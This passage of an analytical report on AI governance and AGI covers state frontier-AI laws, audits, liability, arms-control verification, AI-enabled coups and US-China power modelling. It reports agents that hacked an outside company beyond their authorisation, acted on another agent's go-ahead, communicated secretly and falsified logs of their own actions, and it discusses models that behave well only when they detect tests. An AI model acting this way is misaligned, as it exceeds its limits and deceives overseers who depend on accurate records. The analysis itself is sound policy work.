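Baum describes how near-term policy could build this capacity. Work on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons had already led legal scholars to study AI's technical details, and rules for present systems create demand for officials who understand those systems. He admits that governments will struggle to hire such people while companies pay so much more. The EU's experience after 2021 is roughly what he would have hoped for. Its bureaucracy began by regulating hiring tools and now employs people to evaluate the most powerful models.

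The capacity to inspect AI systems is useful only if inspectors have access to the system and governments act on their findings. An office that is good at examining commercial models would have little access to the first AGI if it belonged to a foreign military, or to a developer that never offered it for sale.

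## Five governance questions followed from present systems to AGI

This section follows five questions from present systems to AGI: who examines an AI system, what an agent may do, who pays for harm, how countries can check an agreement, and who controls surveillance and force. The first has its most concrete current answer in the laws of three American states. These recent laws address whether inspectors ever see a powerful model that its developer keeps for itself, which depends partly on legislation.

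### Who tests and audits a model?

California's law on the most powerful models took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Illinois has the newest and strictest law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

The three laws have much in common, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.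 They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The state and the public receive a redacted copy of the report.

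Illinois also partly covers an AGI that never reaches the market. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. But the engrossed text (a version from before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. It also makes the audit duty depend on revenue, so a laboratory funded by investors and with no product could build an AGI without being required to have an audit.

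The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own safety plan, so a company could pass by faithfully carrying out a weak plan. The developer and any outside testers it chooses to involve are the ones who test whether the model is dangerous, and their tests become less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested.

A short calculation shows how quickly. If examiners run $n$ independent tests and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests. This assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that it recognises a share $s$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests carry any information, and the bound rises to

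$$\frac{3}{(1-s)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the same clean result only shows that the rate is below 1%. At 99%, the bound rises to 10%, and if the model recognises every test, no number of tests can show how it behaves in use. The assumption is pessimistic because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. But the examiners usually don't know $s$, so they can't correct for it.

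Examiners can also be outmatched by the AI systems they investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, describes an early trial of outside examination prompted by the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working with some 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the records they examined, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the account of their own actions, always on a small scale.

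OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact anything not already public. The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access like the one in Illinois would ease that worry, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

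The rules on access, independence and conflicts of interest should carry over to AGI, because they concern people and companies. Behavioural tests carry over only if examiners can make them indistinguishable from real use or support them with evidence the model can't influence, such as records of its training. Skilled auditors would be worth having in either case, and Latham & Watkins expect them to be scarce even for present models.

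### What may an agent do, and who answers when it exceeds that?

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a resulting security incident on 5 July didn't know that the agents had improvised a message board or realise what the communication meant. Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

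OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During the attack, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

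The July evidence suggests that stating the agents' limits more clearly, a common recommendation after such incidents, would not have been enough, because some agents had understood the limits. One noted in its reasoning that the attack on an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then weighed this against reaching its goal. Another observed that its instructions covered a designated target and no outside company, and paused. A third agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

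OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded increasingly elaborate forms of cheating, and partly to the test itself. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible.

The go-ahead also raises an old problem of delegation. A clerk can't authorise another clerk to spend money that neither is allowed to spend, and an employer who gives orders through several layers of staff relies on everyone knowing this. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed to them by other agents. A rule that permission comes only from a person with the authority to give it would apply equally to an AGI, if the AGI followed it.

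In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

OpenAI responded by quarantining the main model involved, delaying some training and tightening its test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's longer-term plans into containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposes going further by having outside researchers establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.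 METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The Illinois law, had it been in force, might not have required a report to the state. It lists four kinds of reportable incident. Three require death, injury or damage on the catastrophic scale, none of which occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The falsified records might qualify, but a lawyer could argue that they don't. The 72-hour deadline also starts running only when the developer has learned enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so it doesn't speed up a developer that hasn't noticed one.

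Today the operator is responsible for what an AI system does. This would still be a sensible rule for AGI, because the operator can decide whether to run the system at all. How well the rule protects people depends on whether the operator finds out in time and can intervene. OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the first sign to an effective response, even though its agents left most of their reasoning in plain text. An AGI that concealed its actions better could leave the operator fully accountable for something the operator could neither see nor stop. Practice in investigating incidents therefore seems the most useful thing to carry over, and developers can only get it from incidents like this one.

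### Who pays for harm?

The state laws do little to compensate victims. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the statute, with civil penalties of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest property loss that the law counts as catastrophic is $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum penalty for a first violation. The law gives victims no new right to sue, so they would have to rely on ordinary rules about negligence or defective products.

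Ordinary lawsuits can be much more expensive, but a developer can lose no more than it owns, so the earlier containment formula needs a cap. If the developer's assets are worth $A$, a precaution that costs $K$ a year and lowers the chance of disaster from $p$ to $q$ pays for itself, from the developer's point of view, only when

$$(p-q)\,\min(L, A) > K$$

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and can take a precaution that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the disaster would do $200 billion of damage, the precaution prevents an expected loss of $2 billion a year and is well worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution saves it an expected $0.5 billion a year, and a purely self-interested developer will not pay for it. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the expected benefit to society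 rises to $10 billion a year, but the developer's benefit is still $0.5 billion.

A company close to AGI would be enormously valuable and so would have more to lose, but only up to a point. Much of its value would be expected profits, which could vanish in the same disaster that produced the claims. Its executives might still take care for non-financial reasons that the formula leaves out, such as reputation, conscience or their own survival.

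Nuclear law deals with this problem by making operators share the cost. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. AI developers could have a similar pool, and an insurer with its own money at stake would have reason to inspect the developers it covers. But no insurer could cover a trillion dollars of damage, and insurers set premiums from records of past losses, which don't exist for AGI.

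In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another way around the limit, in which courts would award punitive damages for smaller, recoverable accidents when the same conduct also risked a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. In the example above, suppose there are ten recoverable accidents for every 200 billion dollar disaster, and the precaution halves the frequency of both. A court could charge an extra 20 billion dollars for each recoverable accident. Because the precaution would prevent one such accident every ten years on average, it would save the developer 2 billion dollars a year in punitive damages, and the developer would now pay the 1 billion for it.

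The July break-in would suit Weil's scheme, but the scheme needs recoverable accidents to be fairly common and a court willing to put a dollar value on a disaster that hasn't happened. If the disaster in the example were a trillion-dollar one, the extra charge would have to be 100 billion dollars, which the developer again couldn't pay.

Liability carries over to AGI for harms that a developer can afford to compensate, which could include most everyday harms. After a permanent disaster, however, assigning liability would serve no purpose. Courts and insurers would still be useful in ordinary cases, but they could not be the main protection against extreme ones.

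### How can states verify an agreement?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other keeps to this. Each can observe the other's missiles and submarines, but not how much an officer relies on a computer's recommendation.

In 2018, Dafoe conjectured that six conditions would make cooperation between states on transformative AI more likely, and judged how well AI met each one. The right-hand column of the table adds how the prospect of AGI would probably affect each condition.

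| Condition | Dafoe's judgment of AI in 2018 | Probable effect if AGI seems close |
|---|---|---|
| All parties see a strong interest in agreeing | Promising, if they come to fear an unrestrained race | Better if they fear the same disaster, worse if one expects to win |
| The parties otherwise trust one another | Fairly good, since China and the West were cooperating more than rivals in past arms races | Small compared with the effect of general political relations, which have worsened |
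| They agree on what compliance means | Poor | Worse, because nobody agrees on what counts as AGI |
| Compliance is easy, public and quick to verify | Poor, though new technical tools might help | Worse if a breakthrough needs no visible new facility |
| A party that is cheated loses little | Poor, though new technical tools might help | Much worse if a short secret lead could be decisive |
| The parties have few other incentives to cheat | Poor | Worse, because the prize is larger |

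In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why verification is so difficult. They argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because of two properties. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so an inspector has to look closely to tell them apart. It is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who looks closely will learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

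Nuclear inspections avoid the second problem. An inspector at a power station learns a lot about the country's nuclear programme but very little about its tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states accepted intrusive visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They call proposals for a similar agency for AI "fundamentally flawed" because AI inspections lack this limit. To check what an advanced model is for, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use.

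This argument is convincing for agreements on how states use AI, but weaker for agreements on how much of it they build. Training the largest models requires data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that specialised chips keep records that inspectors could use to detect a forbidden training run without learning most of the developer's secrets. Nobody has tried this between rival states. It would also become less useful if better methods let a developer reach AGI with a modest number of chips. Vaynman and Volpe also have doubts, because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek built competitive models despite American limits on chip exports. The limits did fail to hold China back, but they could fail in this way even if chips are easy to count.

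Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. They point out that in the early 1960s, rockets for nuclear missiles and rockets for satellites were deployed in much the same way. By the 1970s the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos and kept their space rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. Neither side had done this for arms control. They suggest that governments could deliberately create a similar difference for AI, for example by requiring military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on distinct hardware or explain their decisions in ways an auditor can follow.

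A "cartel" of leading states and AI companies would set and enforce these standards. Members would have special privileges, and a country that wanted their military AI or their protection would have to adopt the standards too. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began partly to keep competition between nuclear exporters fair and later did more to prevent the spread of weapons.

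A watermark, however, identifies only systems whose owners are willing to label them. A government that wanted to cheat would run military AI on unmarked civilian systems, and inspectors could find these only through the kind of search that the dead zone makes unacceptable. The scheme also doesn't address a civilian AGI that escapes its developer's control.

Vaynman and Volpe state the conditions under which the cartel could work, and these conditions make its application to AGI doubtful. Reaching AGI first must not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries. A secret advantage must be short-lived and limited in size, and the rules must not expose strategically important corporate secrets. They expect the leading powers to reach milestones close together and in public view. They acknowledge that if this is wrong, the incentive to cheat could be too strong for anyone to agree to a cartel.

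One of Dafoe's less ambitious suggestions is an international agency that only sets safety standards. He distinguishes it from agencies that also verify compliance, enforce it, or own the dangerous technology, and he thinks it is almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. It could help states agree on what compliance means before anyone has solved verification. There is hardly a working answer at present that could carry over to AGI, but states can carry over people with practice in negotiating and testing one.

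### Who controls surveillance and force?

Police and border forces already use AI to identify people. Since October 2025 the European Union's Entry/Exit System has recorded the faces and fingerprints of most short-stay visitors from outside the EU. In Britain, South Wales Police scanned crowds with live facial recognition until 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled this unlawful, partly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

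The usual safeguard is a person who decides what to do about the computer's result. The EU AI Act, for instance, will require two people to confirm many biometric matches before anyone acts on them, although European or national law can exempt police and border forces. An officer can also refuse to act on a result, and a court can question an officer who does act.

People who carry out orders have sometimes protected a whole political system by refusing to do so. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

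Dafoe warns that autonomous weapons could allow a dictator to repress people without the consent of military officers or personnel, which has historically been one check on leaders. He also expects cheap surveillance, lie detection and persuasion to shift power to states. Personal AI advisers might instead help citizens take part in politics, and cryptography might let the police search data for evidence of crime without reading everyone's private messages. But he thinks good personal advisers may require something close to AGI and so arrive late. If he is right, governments could have the new tools of control for a long time before citizens have the tools to balance them.

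In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the point about consent to explain how a small group could seize power. Anyone who tries this today needs many people to cooperate, and AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that need. The paper describes three dangers. A leader might deploy systems that are openly loyal to him personally. Somebody might give AI systems a secret loyalty that persists as they spread through the government and the army. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattack or weapons design. In all three cases the AI does what somebody wants, so none of them requires it to escape human control.

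They recommend that developers and governments forbid such uses before the systems exist, check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to strong capabilities among several parties that can watch one another. Checking for hidden loyalties is a form of model audit, so it has the weakness described above. A model with a secret loyalty would probably behave normally whenever it detected a test.

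Automation could make unlawful repression harder. Soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, and a government could in principle deploy machines that always refuse them. But human soldiers decide partly independently whether to refuse, while a thousand copies of the same model will probably all refuse or all obey. The outcome then depends mainly on who trained the model, who can change it, and who decides what is lawful. A leader who controls the courts could use even an army that always obeys the law against his opponents.

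The question of who may watch and coerce people still applies to AGI, and it becomes more important. The main safeguard today is the judgment of people in the chain of command, which automation would remove. Courts and parliaments could replace it with conditions on what governments may buy and who may change the software. They have the expertise and authority to begin now, but they would have much less power to do this once a government had an automated force that no longer depended on anyone's agreement.

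### The five verdicts

| Question | Does the question carry over? | Does today's answer carry over? | Does institutional capacity carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests and audits a model? | Yes | Partly: rules on access and independence do, but behavioural tests may not | Yes, if auditors can keep up with the models |
| What may an agent do, and who answers for it? | Yes | Partly: the operator stays responsible, but correction afterwards may come too late | Yes, above all experience in investigating incidents |
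| Who pays for harm? | For harms that somebody survives and can price | Only up to what the developer, its insurers and any common pool can pay | For ordinary harms, but not for extreme ones |
| How can states verify an agreement? | Yes | There is hardly an answer to carry over | Yes, and it is most of what carries over |
| Who controls surveillance and force? | Yes | No, where it relies on officers who can refuse | Only if courts and parliaments act before automation |

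## How AGI could change the balance of power between states

The balance of power is the distribution of economic and military strength among states. Present AI has some direct military uses, but it affects national power mainly through the economy. When firms and ministries get more done with the same staff, output grows. A government with a larger economy can collect more tax, buy more weapons and lend more to its allies.

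The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that using AI widely matters more than inventing it. He distinguishes innovation capacity, a state's ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through many kinds of production. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. Their full benefits come only after people in those industries invent things to go with them. Electricity, for example, needed reorganised factories and household appliances.

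Ding's main historical case is the rise of the American economy between 1870 and 1914. American firms adopted machine tools in almost every branch of industry and used them to make interchangeable parts, and Ding thinks this was a key reason the American economy kept growing faster than the British and German ones. He denies that the United States owed its rise to dominance in the period's great inventions in electricity and chemicals.

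The same logic applies to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises output by 20% wherever people use it well. A country that leads in research but uses AI in only a tenth of its economy gains 2%. A rival that copies the technology later and uses it in half of its economy gains 10%.

Ding thinks China is better at developing new technology than at spreading its use. Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023, but in 2018 the share of Chinese firms using cloud computing was less than half the American share, which was over 85%. He blames the slow spread partly on censorship, rules on where firms may store data, and a shortage of trained staff. Most of his figures come from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how Chinese firms use AI in 2026, but his historical argument doesn't depend on them.

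However, AGI could weaken the historical argument. People took decades to reorganise industry around electricity, whereas an AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself, such as redesigning a firm's procedures and writing its software. It would still need machines, electricity, permits and customers' trust. AGI would therefore probably spread faster than electricity did, but nobody knows how much faster.

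### From a head start to a decisive advantage

Some writers expect the first state with AGI to pull so far ahead that diffusion no longer helps its rivals. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage sets the bar at "complete world domination". Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, quotes this definition and asks when a smaller lead could grow into something similar. The argument that AGI would give its first owner such an advantage has four steps:

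1. The first state with AGI uses it to automate AI research, so its systems improve faster.
2. Its lead grows, because it makes improvements faster than rivals can copy them.
3. It uses the better systems throughout its economy, which outgrows the economies of its rivals.
4. It turns its economic and technical lead into military force that no rival can resist.

The first step is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Sytsma cites a 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that software improvements now have the same effect as doubling AI developers' computing power about every six months. Eth and Davidson think this doubling time might fall to one or two months if AI did the research. The main doubt is whether there would be enough chips for experiments, since a million automated researchers would have to share the same data centres that a thousand human ones would use. Anthropic's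 *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. Anthropic would benefit commercially from limits on its Chinese rivals, but if it is right, the supply of chips would also limit how much automation could speed up the leader.

The second step is the crux, and Sytsma's model makes it precise. Let $\Delta x$ be the gap between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, and $\Delta z$ the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as chips are plentiful, the two gaps change at the rates

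$$\frac{d(\Delta x)}{dt} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z \qquad \frac{d(\Delta z)}{dt} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

Here $\beta$ is how much developers learn from wide use, and $\rho$ is how much better AI speeds up adoption. The most important number is $\lambda_x$. If it is negative, a lead in quality tends to shrink because rivals copy it, but if it is positive, the lead reinforces itself, as it would if the better AI also did better research.

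A lead can also grow when $\lambda_x$ is negative. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9, so with plentiful chips each gap would widen the other, and both would roughly double every year. In general, the gaps grow in this way when $\beta\rho$ exceeds $\lambda_x\lambda_z$. So diffusion, which Ding presents as the way to overtake a technological leader, could also entrench a leader that adopts its own inventions quickly.

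Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering twenty years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and the other parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 80% of them, the underlying forces widened the gap. In about half of all simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and 96% of these extreme outcomes had a positive $\lambda_x$. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of extreme outcomes from 46% to 62%, while the share in which the gap closed stayed near 20%.

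It would be a mistake to read these percentages as probabilities. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from the range between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five in eight simulations assumed from the start that a lead in quality feeds on itself. He set the upper end of the range with the formula

$$\lambda_x \approx \theta \, s \,(m-1) \times 1.4$$

The 1.4 is the present yearly rate of software progress, and $m$, set at 4, is the factor by which automated research multiplies it. Half of that progress counts towards the quality of AI ($s = 0.5$), and rivals fail to copy a quarter of the speed-up ($\theta = 0.25$). The result is about 0.5. Nobody has measured $\theta$ for AGI, and it is what people disagree on when they argue about the second step. The formula also gives the speed at which a leader pulls away if its research advantage stays constant. A positive $\lambda_x$ in the model is a stronger assumption,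 because it makes the leader pull away faster and faster.

The simulations are more useful for showing why a follower needs to know which kind of lead it faces. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. A forceful package of measures that slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases with a negative $\lambda_x$ but only 12% of those with a positive one.

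Ding's history applies to the third step, economic conversion. Sytsma assumes throughout his analysis that AGI works reliably and stays under control, and for most of it that AGI can replace human workers perfectly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of rivalry between the United States and China from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The state would have to use it for particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

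Even a huge economic lead doesn't give a state control over others, as Sytsma also points out. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until August 1949 and had by far the largest economy, but it could not prevent Soviet control of Eastern Europe or the first Soviet bomb. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and few Americans wanted another war. An AGI monopoly could be more useful, since the AI could help design weapons and plan their use, but the leading state would still need factories, time and a willingness to threaten war. Nuclear deterrence might also let a much poorer state hold out, though experts disagree about whether AGI could defeat it.

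A leading state might be able to skip the third step if its AGI found a weapon that needed little industry, such as a way into every rival's computer networks. Otherwise, all four steps have to succeed before rivals catch up. A decisive advantage is therefore most plausible if research speeds up several times over and rivals can't copy the results, and neither condition has a precedent.

### Five mechanisms and four phases

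In the four-step argument, AGI strengthens whoever has it first. CNAS proposes five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, at least two of which could weaken the leader. The examples and limits in the table are illustrations that do not come from CNAS.

| Mechanism | How it could shift power | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | AGI does the work of millions of extra staff | Power stations and factories take years to build |
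| Influence over the global information environment | People abroad get their news, schooling and advice from one country's AI | Governments can support alternatives, and users may distrust a foreign system |
| New military capabilities | AGI plans operations, finds software flaws and designs weapons | Armed forces have to build, test and learn to use what it designs |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | AGI damages its own country first, or every country | A developer can deploy it slowly, at the cost of some of its lead |
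| Downstream political effects | Mass unemployment or extreme inequality weakens a government at home | A government can share out the gains, if it can collect and agree to spend them |

Reaching AGI first would be a disadvantage if the leading state lost control of it and its rivals could learn from the result. Domestic upheaval could also hurt the leader most, because its workers would lose their jobs first. Sytsma's model leaves out both effects, so its hundredfold gaps apply to a leader that has avoided them.

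CNAS also divides the approach to AGI into four phases, in which governments face different choices:

- Both states are pursuing AGI. Limits on the eventual leader are easiest to agree now, while neither knows who it will be.
- One state is on the cusp of AGI. The follower may fear that it is running out of time, which could tempt it to attack.
- One state has AGI and the other does not. The leader decides how widely to use and share it, and the follower tries to build or copy it.
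- Both states have AGI. The advantage then depends more on who uses it better, as in Ding's account of earlier technologies.

CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This makes sense only if the third phase ends with the follower catching up. If the first state had a decisive advantage, it could prevent or punish the theft.

CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI doesn't arrive at a single, observable moment. A government might then be in the third phase without knowing it, or wrongly believe that its rival had reached it. CNAS therefore recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and include AGI in its talks with China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks.

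### What a lag is worth

How much power shifts depends largely on how long the third phase lasts. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One gets AGI and grows at 30% a year, a rate economists often use as a benchmark for explosive growth, while the other keeps growing at an ordinary 3%. After ten years, the leader's economy is about 13.8 times its original size and the follower's about 1.3 times, so the leader produces 91% of their combined output.

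Now suppose the follower also reaches 30% growth after two years. The leader pulls ahead during those two years, but after that both economies grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays the same. If $L$ is the lag in years, the leader's economy ends up larger than the follower's by the factor

$$R = \left(\frac{1.30}{1.03}\right)^{L}$$

A two-year lag gives $R \approx 1.59$, so the leader holds about 61% of joint output after ten years. The leader is clearly stronger but far from able to ignore its rival. The table shows the leader's share for other lags and growth rates, again with both economies equal at the start.

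| Growth with AGI | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 5 years | Follower never catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 51% | 53% | 58% | 66% |
| 30% a year | 52% | 61% | 76% | 91% |
| 100% a year | 56% | 79% | 97% | Over 99% |

The length of the lag matters as much as the growth rate. The logarithm of $R$ is the lag multiplied by the difference between the two logarithmic growth rates, so doubling either has the same effect. Predicting the shift in power therefore requires an estimate of the lag as well as of growth. A state whose economy doubled every year would gain less of an advantage over a rival four months behind than a state growing 30% a year would gain over a rival two years behind.

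However, the example assumes that the leader doesn't use its head start to stop the follower from catching up, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips. If the leader succeeded, a two-year lag could become permanent. Economic output can also be a poor measure of military strength when technology changes quickly. A follower with 39% of joint output but two-year-old software in its air defences might be much weaker than its economy suggests.

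### How far behind are the followers?

The best recent measurements concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The research institute Epoch AI compared the best of these with the best closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

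The average lag was four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. The average gap was 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two institutes used different tests and periods, so their results are better evidence that open models lag by several months than that the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts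 the lag at about seven months on a narrower test of visual reasoning, in which models interpreted photographs of furniture assembly.

The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. The post also notes that private tests often run open models through outside providers, who may serve degraded versions, and this would make the gap look larger than it is.

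Leading companies also don't always release their best models. This would matter much more for AGI, which a developer might keep for its own research. The published estimate of the lag could then stay at four months while the actual lag grew.

Open-weight models are a useful but imperfect stand-in for Chinese models. Many of the strongest come from China. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, so in the spring of 2026 the open-weight lag was probably a fair measure of the Chinese lag. But a Chinese laboratory could have a better model that it doesn't publish.

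How followers have kept up may matter more for AGI than how many months behind they are. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, describes "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and train their own models on the answers. This partly makes up for the chips that American export controls deny them. It requires access to the leader's model, so if AGI stayed inside one company or government, followers would lose this shortcut when it mattered most.

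If progress sped up, the same lag in time would also mean a larger gap in capability. If AI improved three times as fast as now, a follower four months behind would have three times as much progress to catch up on. To stay only 8 index points behind, it would have to cut its lag to about six weeks.

A lag between models also differs from the lag in the growth example, which measures when a whole economy speeds up. A country that downloads a model four months after the leader still has to find the chips to run it, and its firms have to adopt it. Those steps could take years, as Ding's history suggests, though they would slow the leader too, and the follower might even finish them first. The evidence on models therefore supports a short lag in knowledge under present conditions, but it doesn't show how long the economic lag would be.

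### Is China pursuing AGI or adoption?

A short lag would help China less if its government didn't want to build AGI, and analysts disagree about whether it does. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top priority and that Beijing treats frontier research and wide adoption as inseparable. He traces the goal from a 2017 national plan to an institute for general AI founded in Beijing in 2020, and then to a Shanghai research programme of April 2025. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI+" with 2027, 2030 and 2035 milestones for using AI across the economy. Johnson considers the plan a commitment to AGI.

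In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI. He cites reports that most delegates who discussed AGI at the 2024 session of China's legislature saw it as a distant goal. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly describes Chinese investments as narrower than American ones and aimed at manufacturing and consumer products. An essay in The Wire China calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI between the two countries misleading.

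Johnson and Rinehart rely on the same April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership. Johnson quotes Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", while Rinehart quotes the state broadcaster's headline about an "application-oriented approach". The official account contains both messages. Chinese statements are also harder to interpret because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which could describe an ordinary chatbot.

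Johnson shows that Chinese institutions work on general AI with official support, but his evidence that AGI is central to national strategy is weaker. The passages he quotes from the AI+ plan concern agents, scientific models and adoption by industry, and he infers the link to AGI himself. Rinehart wrote before the plan came out, and an official meeting summary may not reveal everything the leaders want. CNAS, writing in August 2026, finds a "messy and still-developing mix". It thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so.

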